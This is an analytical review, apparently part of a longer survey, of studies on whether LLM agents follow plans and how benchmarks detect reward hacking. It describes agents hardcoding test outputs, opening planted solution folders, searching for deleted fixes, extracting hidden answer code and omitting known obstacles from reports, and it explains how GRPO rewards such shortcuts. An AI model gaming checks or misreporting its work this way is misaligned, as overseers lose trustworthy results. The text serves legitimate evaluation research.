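The researchers repeated the experiments on SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection whose bugs are less likely to be in the models' training data. They used only the 31 bugs that at least one model could fix with the standard plan. Compliance was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models mostly alternated between reading and patching, often without reaching validation.

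### Workflows learned in training

Liu and colleagues attribute many departures from the plan to workflows the models learned in training. Each model had its own default way of working even though the harness and the bugs were the same, so the differences must come from the models. Devstral-small, for example, went through most of the standard phases without being told to, and it kept reproducing bugs before patching them even when the plan said otherwise.

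It is fair to call such a default a "habit", because the model performs a phase unprompted even after researchers remove it from the plan. But the experiments do not show which part of training produced the default, because nobody retrained a model. Reproducing a bug before patching it is also sensible, so a model might choose that order from general knowledge of programming.

The paper's other proposed causes are also conjectures to varying degrees.

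| Proposed cause | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The plan loses influence as the context fills up | Reminders raised success | Whether any reminder of the task would have helped |
| Models have memorised the bugs or the usual workflow | Compliance fell on the less familiar collection | The bugs there were also harder |
| Training for short-term reward broke DeepSeek-R1's tool calls | None from these experiments | Whether reward had anything to do with it |

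Reminders barely changed the compliance score of GPT-5 mini, which often left out reproduction. If models skipped phases mainly because they forgot the instruction, as can happen when a long context weakens an early one, reminders should have raised compliance in all of them, especially GPT-5 mini. A learned preference, or a judgement that the test was unnecessary, fits the result better than forgetting.

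### Plans that agents write themselves

An agent might ignore a plan from someone else but follow its own. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan before each task and then work in the ordinary agent loop with the plan in the prompt. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, the household simulation ALFWorld, and two tests of website use, Mind2Web and WebArena.

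A rule-based program compared each plan with the agent's actions. A run counted as faithful only if the agent took every action the plan called for, in the planned order. The agent could take extra actions in between.

According to the paper's abstract, 22–45% of runs were faithful on three of the benchmarks, but the detailed results for those three range from 12.1% for Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench Verified to 44.6% for DeepSeek-V4 on Mind2Web. On WebArena, the rates were between 42.2% and 67.9%.

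Agents were much less likely to carry out longer plans in full. This is partly because a single missed step makes the whole run unfaithful, and longer plans have more steps to miss. Under the constant-error model, an agent that carries out each step 90% of the time completes a 5-step plan 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and a 12-step plan 28% of the time (0.9¹²).

Running the same arithmetic backwards gives the chance per step that would produce each observed rate. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-35B, calculated with the midpoint of each range of plan lengths.

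| Benchmark | Faithful, 4–5 steps | Faithful, 6–7 steps | Faithful, 8–10 steps | Implied chance per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 80%, 70%, 61% |
| Mind2Web | 31.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 77%, 77%, 76% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% | 72%, 74%, 73% |
| WebArena | 59.1% | 39.7% | 18.4% | 89%, 87%, 83% |

On Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified, the implied chance of following each step hardly changes with plan length, so longer plans failed the strict test more often because they had more steps to miss. On ALFWorld and WebArena, the agent seems to have followed each step less reliably when the plan was long. But models probably write longer plans for harder tasks, so length may not be the cause.

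### When code enforces the structure

Oota and colleagues also wrote programs that made the agent follow a plan's structure. One carried out a fixed list of steps, and another revised the remaining steps after each result. A hierarchical version divided the task into subgoals and gave them to separate workers. A search version tried up to four complete plans, each from a fresh start, and had a language model pick the best run.

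The table gives the success rates for DeepSeek-V4, with the best of the four enforced structures in the last column.

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Fixed list enforced | Best structure enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 91.8% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 58.0% (search) |
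| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% (search) |

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference. Forcing the agent to follow a fixed list, the most literal way of keeping to a plan, helped somewhat on ALFWorld but reduced success on WebArena by 10 percentage points. The large gains came from structures that also split up the task or had the agent try it several times, so those gains can't be attributed only to the agent following its plan more closely.

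Because the search version had the advantage of several attempts, the researchers ran the ordinary agent three times and had the same judge choose among its runs. Search still did better by 12 to 38 percentage points on ALFWorld and 15 to 23 on WebArena, so repeated attempts explain only part of its lead. On Mind2Web, the difference was smaller and depended on the model.

The last column also benefits from hindsight, because it shows whichever structure worked best on each benchmark. When DeepSeek-V4 chose the structure for each task itself, its success rate was 72.1% on ALFWorld and 46.0% on WebArena. Across all the models and benchmarks, the models' choices did no better than the same choices randomly shuffled among the tasks. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and likewise found that extra software around the model doesn't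 consistently make agents more reliable.

Enforcement nevertheless let models complete many tasks they had otherwise failed, without changing their weights. Gemma-4-26B completed 15.3% of the ALFWorld tasks with a plan in its prompt and 60.0% with an enforced hierarchy. Whatever caused the difference, most of the additional tasks it completed were within its abilities.

### Runs that leave the usual path

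Agents often have no written plan, so Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, compared their actions with what successful agents usually do. The data came from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 office and programming tasks three times. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, ignoring their order, and called this list the canonical path. When scoring a model, Lee made the list without runs from that model's family, so that the model could not help define its own standard.

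Adherence is the number of tools that appear both in the run and on the list, divided by the number that appear in either. If the list contains A, B and C and an agent uses A, B and D, its adherence is 2/4, or 0.5.

Lee focused on cases where the same model had both succeeded and failed at the same task, which holds the model's ability and the task's difficulty constant. Adherence was on average 0.060 higher in the successful runs, and the difference remained after Lee adjusted for run length and removed tools specific to a task's subject. The difference was small, and adherence was higher in the successful runs in only about 60% of cases.

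Based on Lee's counts, only about 15% of failed runs were on tasks that the same model completed in another of its three attempts. The rest were on tasks that the model failed all three times. It would probably complete some of those tasks if given more attempts, but the three recorded attempts provide no evidence that it can.

Lee argues that leaving the canonical path causes failure. Lee assumes that the random choices a model makes while generating text are unrelated to how likely a run is to succeed. Even if this is true, randomness affects everything in a run, including which file the agent opens and how it reads an error message. One misreading could cause the agent both to use unusual tools and to fail. Lee acknowledges that the data cannot rule out such a common cause.

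Failure can also lower adherence directly. In one example, the usual tools for a task were ones for fetching data, writing a file and declaring the task finished. The successful run took six steps. The failed run began with the same five steps, then fetched a web page in the wrong format and made another 32 unusual calls. It scored badly partly because, unlike other agents, it never got as far as writing the file.

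Halfway through, successful and failed runs had nearly the same adherence, and a small gap became detectable only three-quarters of the way through. Lee takes this as evidence that agents drift gradually rather than make a single mistake early on. But the measure records only the names of tools, so an early mistake could also explain the late gap. An agent that reads the wrong file at step 3 uses the same tool as one that reads the right file, and the mistake may affect its choice of tools only much later.

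Lee also found that departures come in clusters. An unusual tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely after another unusual call than after a usual one. Drift might lead to more drift, but the pattern might also reflect ordinary work, since an agent that opens one web page often opens several. The effect was almost as large in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7).

The paper proposes restarting the least adherent third of runs when they are three-quarters complete, and estimates that this would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has tried this, and the estimate assumes that the new runs would be as adherent as successful ones. About 49% of all runs in the mixed cases succeeded, so the gain would be about half as large if the restarted runs only matched that average. A proper test would copy a run at the three-quarter point, continue one copy unchanged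 and steer the other back toward the usual tools.

### Where long runs break

Researchers can also deliberately lengthen a task to see where agents begin to fail. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this with HORIZON, a benchmark that covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. In all four areas, GPT-5 mini and Claude 4 Sonnet handled small extensions better than larger ones, and their success dropped sharply at some point.

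How much a task could be lengthened before agents failed differed by area. On websites, success rates dropped sharply after very small extensions, but agents working with operating systems and databases could handle longer ones. Robots that could reliably move a single block might fail completely when they had to perform three actions in a row. These areas are hard to compare because the researchers lengthened the tasks in different ways. For databases and operating systems, they added steps to a single task. For websites and robots, they joined several independent tasks together, which also required the agent to keep track of more than one goal.

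*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond when a planned route fails. It has 327 retail tasks, such as finding the status of a refund, and 1,665 tools that the agent has to search for as it works. A task takes about 25 turns on average. The harder versions block tools on the obvious route but always leave another way to the answer.

GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks when nothing was blocked and about 30% when only one route remained. When that route was also the longest available, it solved 11.4%. Agents had particular trouble when a broken tool gave no error message, such as a tool that reports a refund's status as "tuna". An explicit error signals that the agent needs a new plan. Without that signal, the agent has to detect that the tool's answer makes no sense.

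These agents failed because they either kept following a route that no longer worked or did not find a longer one. When a planned route stops working, a high score for following the original plan would suggest that the agent failed to adapt.

### How failed runs end

In PlanBench-XL, a run ends when the agent answers or reaches a 100-turn limit that it can see. Every task remains solvable, so an agent that gives up on a blocked route and answers after 30 turns has chosen to stop early. This agent and one still searching at turn 100 both count as failures in the accuracy figures, although only the first has abandoned its task in the usual sense.

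The programming runs also ended in different ways that a pass rate would not show. Without an instruction to validate, GPT-5 mini tended to submit wrong patches that it would otherwise have caught and improved. DeepSeek-R1's runs often ended because the harness stopped them after repeated errors in tool calls. The validation phase was therefore missing for different reasons in the two models' runs, which checking only for its absence would not reveal.

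### How reliable the labels are

All these studies depend on a person or program to label what the agent did. Researchers usually measure agreement between labels with a statistic called kappa (κ), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Label | Sample | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and the automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase of an action (Liu and colleagues) | 320 actions | 0.99, including the program's labels | Included in the same figure |
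| Whether a run kept to its plan (Oota and colleagues) | 100 runs | 0.35 | 0.31 and 0.34 |
| Type of failure (HORIZON) | 40 failed runs | 0.61 | 0.84 with one person |

It is much harder to judge whether an agent kept to a loosely worded plan than whether it edited a file. Two people looking at the same ALFWorld runs disagreed on 29% of them. Oota and colleagues point out that their program's judgments match people's about as well as people's judgments match each other. This gives some support for using the program, but it also means that the reported rates of faithfulness are rough.

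HORIZON sorts failures into seven types: trouble with the environment, misunderstood instructions, false assumptions, planning errors, forgotten constraints, accumulated errors and memory limits. A language model labeled the runs. Its labels matched one annotator's more closely than the two annotators' labels matched each other, so it may have reproduced that annotator's interpretation of the categories. The sample of 40 runs is also small for seven categories in four areas.

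The types can overlap. Suppose the shop's agent changes the interface of the tax module after the engineer told it not to. The cause would be a memory limit if compaction had deleted the instruction, or forgetting if the instruction was still in the context. It could also be a false assumption if the agent believed that no other program used the module. Checking the context would show whether the instruction was there, but not whether the agent overlooked it or decided to ignore it.

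Wang, Bai and colleagues report that planning errors and memory problems come to dominate failures as tasks get longer. Their breakdown of failures by area combines tasks of different lengths, so it can't by itself show this change. It also can't show that a planning error caused a failure. To test that, researchers would have to correct the error and see whether the rest of the run succeeded.

### Harmful and useful departures

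Some departures do harm. When the prompt contained no plan, the DeepSeek models cut their work down to reading and patching and fixed fewer bugs. GPT-5 mini also fixed far fewer bugs when its plan didn't include validation. In the case of the shop's tax bug, an untested patch might correct the double charge for one address but not for another.

Other departures from the plan only skip unnecessary steps. GPT-5 mini skipped reproducing the bug mainly when the bug was easier, which suggests that it wasn't following a fixed habit. Skipping this step still carries a risk, because a reproduction test also helps confirm the fix later.

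Agents can even succeed without finishing their plans. With an enforced hierarchy on ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 completed every planned step in only 37% of tasks but achieved the goal in 84%, so it succeeded with part of the plan undone in at least 47% of tasks. When the program revised the plan after each result, the agent completed every step of every plan but achieved the goal in only 63% of tasks.

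It is harder to establish how often leaving out a step turns failure into success. In 31 cases across the four models in Liu's study, the agent fixed a bug in the run without a plan that it never fixed in three runs with the standard plan. This looks like a benefit of dropping the plan, and the researchers found cases in which a faulty reproduction test had hindered the agent.

Chance could account for many of the 31 cases. An agent that fixes a particular bug 20% of the time will fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and a later success would then look like the effect of the new prompt. Removing only the validation phase produced 32 such cases, even though the agents generally validated their patches anyway. The researchers suspected chance there too.

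Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a warning signal and advise against training agents to maximise it. A harness could detect that an agent is about to submit an untested patch and remind it of the missing phase. The agent could still go ahead if the test were unnecessary. If training rewarded the compliance score, an agent could get full marks for the reproduction phase by writing a useless test, which would also get it past a hook.

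## Tests for shortcuts that satisfy the score but not the task

A pass rate doesn't show whether an agent did the task honestly or took a shortcut, such as writing a useless test. Researchers therefore gather additional evidence. For example, they run extra tests that the agent never sees, audit everything it did, or plant a shortcut and record which agents use it. These methods count different things as reward hacking, so the same model can appear to cheat under one method but not another.

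### Hidden tests that combine visible features

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 programs from written specifications. The programs range from a reader for a common data format, about 1,500 lines long in the researchers' version, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent can run visible tests while it works, and these mostly check one feature each. Afterwards, the researchers run hidden tests that combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test checks all three in one query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, because the specification already requires the features to work together.

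The measure of reward hacking is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

Agents usually passed almost all the visible tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden test scores depended mainly on the hidden tests. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over 25,000. The 90th percentile, the gap that only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. But program length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

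Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps, but no model's average gap was zero. Even a strong model, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, had large gaps of 43 to 48 points with each of three methods for deciding which draft to improve next.

An earlier version of the work gives figures for single models on two other kinds of task. In one, the model had to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors, and the hidden test measured whether a whole training job ran faster. The other was a set of ten scheduling and packing problems with extra hidden cases. The table shows how often the visible score improved but the hidden score did not.

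| Model | Graphics code | Scheduling and packing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

Claude had the highest rate on one kind of task and the lowest on the other. The rates for scheduling and packing are very uncertain because they come from only ten problems.

### Whether ordinary bugs could produce the gap

An agent that does honest work can still show a positive gap between visible and hidden test pass rates, though Zhao and colleagues treat any such gap as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. For example, if each feature of a program works 95% of the time and faults in different features are independent, a visible test of one feature passes 95% of the time, while a hidden test that needs four features passes 81% of the time (0.95⁴). This 14-point gap would tend to grow with program length, because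 longer programs have more features that must work together.

When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote separate code for each feature and never built the shared parts the features needed to work together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The researchers accept that the agent did not do this deliberately.

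They also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for another project. Its gap was 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted faulty programs it should have rejected. The tests used during its development had never checked for this. Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it could equally be described as a requirement that was never tested.

In one clear case, an agent that was supposed to write a C compiler instead wrote a program that returned stored copies of the visible tests' expected outputs. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The software managing the search also contributed to this result. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the software picked the fake because it selects drafts by their visible score.

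In a further experiment, the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set to help separate a lack of skill from a lack of incentive. If an agent can build the shared parts but has had no reason to, the gap should shrink. On the database task it fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the change amounts to about three tests in a single run. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks, probably because the agents found the work too hard.

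### Auditing runs that last for hours

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, looked for cheating in agents' actions as well as in how their programs performed. The 20 tasks include rebuilding well-known web services and translating large programs into another language, and the researchers estimate that each would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. They ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on every task, for a total of 1,300 runs averaging 27.2 million tokens each. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts.

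A language model then read the full record of each run and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 meant the agent had attempted a shortcut, for example by probing the scoring software. A score of at least 0.85 meant the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass. Agents attempted a shortcut in 179 runs (13.8%) and submitted one in 132 (10.2%). None of the 132 earned a reward, because the benchmark's defences caught them all. Before release, the researchers had used other agents to look for ways to cheat and fixed the 12 they found.

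| Model | Runs | Attempted a shortcut | Submitted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 28.5% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 27.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1.0% | 0% |

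GPT-5.5 submitted a shortcut in 52 of the 57 runs where it attempted one, while the two Claude models did so in 2 of 19. Trying a shortcut and submitting it are evidently different tendencies. Reward hacking also varied with the harness. In a separate analysis of failed runs on half the tasks, it accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures in Terminus 2, a simple open harness, and 24% in Codex.

The zero successes cover only shortcuts that the judging model detected. A shortcut that passed the scoring software and that the judge missed would be counted as an honest success, so Desai and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds.

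Runs that attempted a shortcut used 0.05 to 0.45 times as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. The ratio of 0.2 assumed in the toy reward model falls within this range. The lower token use doesn't show that agents took shortcuts to save tokens, because an agent that gives up early on a hard project will use fewer tokens than one that works honestly until time runs out.

Some agents took shortcuts after deciding that the real task was out of reach. One did so after about 25 steps of rebuilding Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many computers. Another worked on a compiler for more than 500 steps before it began faking the results. A third understood what the task required. It acknowledged that it was not supposed to change certain files, but described a way around the rule as "a bit of a loophole" and added, "Thankfully, it's automated grading."

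### Planted shortcuts

An audit depends on someone's judgement of what an agent was trying to do. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) avoids this by planting a shortcut in 89 existing command-line tasks. The shortcut is a folder containing the reference solution and the scoring tests, placed where the agent can find it. Monitoring software records any access to those files. The method can't detect other kinds of cheating, so it also gives only a lower bound on how often agents cheat.

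The researchers ran five models on every task with five versions of the prompt. One version had no warning, and the others ranged from a vague request to avoid unintended solutions to an explicit ban on reading the folder. The table shows the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Vague warning | Warning of a leak | Told to avoid solutions and tests | Told not to read the folder |
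|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |

A warning of a sentence or two removed most of the behaviour in four of the five models. A capacity limit would not disappear so easily. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one run with the vague warning, it considered whether the solution file was the forbidden shortcut and concluded that copying the file was valid problem-solving.

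The rates without a warning are harder to interpret because nobody had told the agents to stay out of the folder. Roth and colleagues write that a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the note only states what the files are for. An agent that looks through a project before starting work might routinely open them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the scoring tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the task without them. The monitoring software counts that run the same as one in which an agent secretly copies the answer.

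Roth and colleagues recommend the vague warning as the most realistic condition, since people who deploy an agent can tell it not to cheat but can't list weaknesses they don't know about. In runs with this warning, agents accessed the files more often on harder tasks, and half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run. Gemini produced 52 of the 113 flagged runs with this warning, so both patterns may mostly reflect Gemini's behavior.

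### Searching for an answer that isn't there

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) studied what agents do when there is no shortcut to find. The 20 tasks came from three large open-source projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler collection LLVM. Each task was based on a change that the project's developers had already made, so a correct answer existed, but Gui removed all later versions from the project's history and blocked network access. Nine models attempted each task three times in the same harness. They could read files but not edit them, and had to produce a plan for the change.

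Gui counted three kinds of search as attempts to cheat. From mildest to most serious, they were looking for versions of the project newer than the one supplied, searching the project's stored data for deleted versions, and searching the rest of the computer for a copy of the answer or the tests. Reading the ordinary project history did not count, and neither did remembering the real fix from training.

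Nearly every model made such attempts. According to Gui, agents typically began with honest work and started searching when it stalled. On a task about a timing fault in Linux, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be hidden in the files. It searched the project, the network and the disk, found nothing, and went back to planning the change. In the other published example, which fits the pattern less well, GLM-5.3 Flash remembered that the real project had fixed the fault, tried to download the fix, and worked out its own solution only after the download failed. Gui does not report how often honest work came first or how long it lasted.

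The models differed widely in how often they made flagged searches. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, both MiniMax models made flagged searches on nine, and Kimi K2.7 did on one. Claude Opus 4.8 did on one of all 20 tasks. For both Kimi and Claude, the flagged task was to fix a fault in how FFmpeg finds an installed library. Gui concedes that fixing such a fault ordinarily involves inspecting the installed software.

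The same concession may apply to a Linux task about a package that depends on a particular version of another package, where the flagged behaviour includes looking at installed packages. A single flagged search in any of the three runs marks the whole task, so the results don't show how often agents searched.

### Whether the search is a learned shortcut

Gui argues that models acquired this behaviour during reinforcement learning in environments that leaked the answer. Developers often build such environments by copying a whole project and rewinding it to an earlier version. If they do this carelessly, the later fix remains in the stored data, and a model that finds it earns the full reward. Training would then reinforce searching for the fix as well as the solution itself.

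Some of the evidence fits this account. The harness and instructions were the same for every model, so the differences between models must come largely from the models themselves. The searches were specialised and followed similar sequences in different models. Claude Opus 4.8 barely searched when attempting the same tasks, so the tasks do not require searching.

These results don't show where the behaviour came from, because Gui did not vary any model's training or examine what the models had trained on. A model could learn from ordinary text that programmers look for an existing fix before writing their own. A capable agent might then try this the first time it gets such a task, if no instruction forbids it. Claude might have avoided searching because it never trained on leaking environments, or because Anthropic later trained it not to search. To tell these explanations apart, researchers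 would need to train copies of one model with and without the leak, as in experiments that vary rewards.

Gui chose tasks hard enough to trigger reward hacking, so the results don't measure how common it is in everyday work. The agents also could not edit the code or test a fix, so they could do little except read and search. In a normal session, a stuck agent could have tried a change.

Gui describes the behaviour as a learned shortcut and "not a sign of intelligence". But a learned shortcut could also be a sign of intelligence, because working out that a benchmark might contain its own answer takes some reasoning, whether or not training rewarded it.

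### One model with three time horizons

Cheating also distorts measures of ability on long tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task that it completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On its standard harness, METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested before. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

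The estimate depends on how METR scores those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

For example, suppose an agent attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three and fails three without cheating, and cheats on the other four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, and its 50% horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%, and the horizon is above 16 hours. If the researchers drop the four cheating runs, the rate is 50%, and the horizon is exactly 16 hours.

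Each rule makes an assumption about what the agent would have done without the shortcut. Scoring the runs as failures assumes it couldn't do the work, scoring them as successes assumes it could, and leaving them out assumes that its honest attempts on other tasks are a fair guide. Leaving them out also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. It concluded from other benchmarks that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

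A time horizon therefore depends on both skill and willingness to do the task as intended. Under METR's usual rule, a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training it not to cheat, even if it learned nothing new about programming. METR also believes that the wording of its prompts affects how often models cheat, so rewording them could also lengthen the horizon.

The scoring rule also matters for the mathematical models of long tasks, since several rely on METR's data. If agents cheat more on longer tasks and METR marks those runs as failures, measured success will fall faster with task length than the agents' skill does. Rerunning the affected tasks with the shortcut removed would give a better estimate of skill, provided the agents did not find another shortcut.

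### Difficulty, length and model strength

The tests' results agree most closely on difficulty, with shortcuts tending to be more common on harder tasks. Agents opened the planted folder more often on harder tasks, and in Gui's study more models tended to search on tasks with less consistent results. In SWE-Marathon, some agents began to cheat after concluding that they could not finish. The toy reward model also predicts this pattern.

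But the studies define difficulty differently. Gui used the spread of rewards across repeated attempts, which is large when an agent sometimes succeeds and small when it always fails, so an impossible task would count as easy. The only two tasks that drew no searches were correcting an email address and adding a standard label to an image format, so there is very little evidence for the comparison with easy work.

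Roth and colleagues classed tasks by how long models took to solve them, which mixes difficulty with length. An agent that works for longer has more chances to come across a shortcut. If an agent had a 0.5% chance of opening the folder at each step, it would do so in 18% of 40-step runs and 63% of 200-step runs, even if difficulty had no influence on its choices. The early accesses count against this explanation, because a constant chance would spread them more evenly. They also count against the idea that agents take shortcuts only when they are stuck. The planted folder was available from the start, whereas finding a weakness in SWE-Marathon's scoring software could take dozens of steps. The timing of shortcuts may depend as much on when an opportunity appears as on when agents get stuck.

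The evidence that task length itself triggers shortcuts is weak. SpecBench's gap grows with program size, but so would the effect of ordinary bugs. SWE-Marathon has no short tasks to compare with its very long ones. Its rate of attempted shortcuts was 13.8%, while agents without a warning opened the planted folder in 23% to 48% of runs on tasks that often took them only minutes. These rates measure different acts, but the second shows that agents take shortcuts on short tasks too. A direct test would offer the same shortcut in short and long versions of one task.

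A stronger model has less to gain from shortcuts but is better at finding them, so greater strength could make shortcuts more or less common. SpecBench reports larger gaps for weaker models, though those gaps also include ordinary mistakes. In SWE-Marathon, GPT-5.5 submitted shortcuts in 26% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 1%, although both were among the strongest models of their time. Their developers' training choices probably explain this difference better than strength does.

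Models also rank differently from one test to another, and no model seems to have a single rate of cheating. MiniMax M2.7 attempted a shortcut in one of its 100 SWE-Marathon runs, but made flagged searches on nine of Gui's ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Roth and colleagues found a similar reversal when they ran four of their models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by breaking the instructions. GLM-5.2 had opened the planted folder most often of the four, but it cheated least on ImpossibleBench. All four cheated on at least 78% of the ImpossibleBench tasks, yet on another benchmark, EvilGenie, none cheated more than 2% of the time.

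Newer models may behave better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test with difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards in its public version, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, never did. However, OpenAI was testing its own models, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. According to OpenAI's safety report on the later GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

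## Experiments that change how a model is trained

A one-sentence warning can stop an agent from opening a folder of planted answers. This shows that the agent can work without the answers, but not why it opens the folder when there is no warning. It might have learned to do so in reinforcement learning, picked up the idea from text about programming, or worked it out during the task. Comparing models from different companies cannot settle the question, because the models differ in size, data and many stages of training. To show directly that training caused a tendency, researchers have to train copies of one model that differ in only one aspect of training, then test them on the same tasks. Outsiders cannot retrain a closed model, so most of these experiments use small open ones.

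### How a reward strengthens a shortcut

Many of the experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning. Once each of several attempts at a task has its reward R, the training software calculates the attempt's advantage A, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBudget*, write this as

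A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Finally, the software adjusts the weights to make the tokens in attempts with a positive A more probable, and those in attempts with a negative A less probable.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the shop's tax bug, which is too hard for it. Seven honest attempts fail and get a reward of 0. The eighth deletes the failing test, passes and gets a reward of 1. The deletion has an advantage of about 2.6, and each honest attempt has about −0.4. If the bug were easier and four of the honest attempts had also passed, all five successful attempts would have an advantage of about 0.8. Training therefore reinforces the same shortcut more than three times as strongly when every honest attempt fails.

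In this form of training, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a positive advantage makes reading the right file, deleting the test and writing a false report of success all more probable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can earn the same score if the check looks only at the final answer. But the model has to produce a shortcut at least once before training can strengthen it. If all eight attempts are honest and all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

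### Training with a faulty check

In November 2025, Anthropic published an influential experiment, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved badly in unrelated tests. This account follows the description in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026).

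Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether this depended on Anthropic's unpublished training methods. They repeated the experiment on programming-contest problems with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS. The check had three known flaws, one of which let a program add a configuration file that reported failed tests as passed.

In one version, the prompt described the flaws and told the model not to exploit them, but all four models learned to exploit them under most training settings. In another version, the prompt did not mention the flaws, and the models learned about them from about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did, so knowing about a shortcut was evidently not enough for a model to learn to exploit it during training.

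The researchers also trained control models on the same tasks with the flaws removed, to test whether learning to cheat caused other bad behaviour. The results were mixed. The Olmo models that had learned about the flaws from documents misbehaved in 6% to 13% of cases on average across six tests, mostly because they often framed a colleague in one test. The increase over the control was clear for the larger Olmo model but less certain for the smaller one. Reading the documents had also made two of the four models behave worse before reinforcement learning began, so rewards cannot explain all of the effect.

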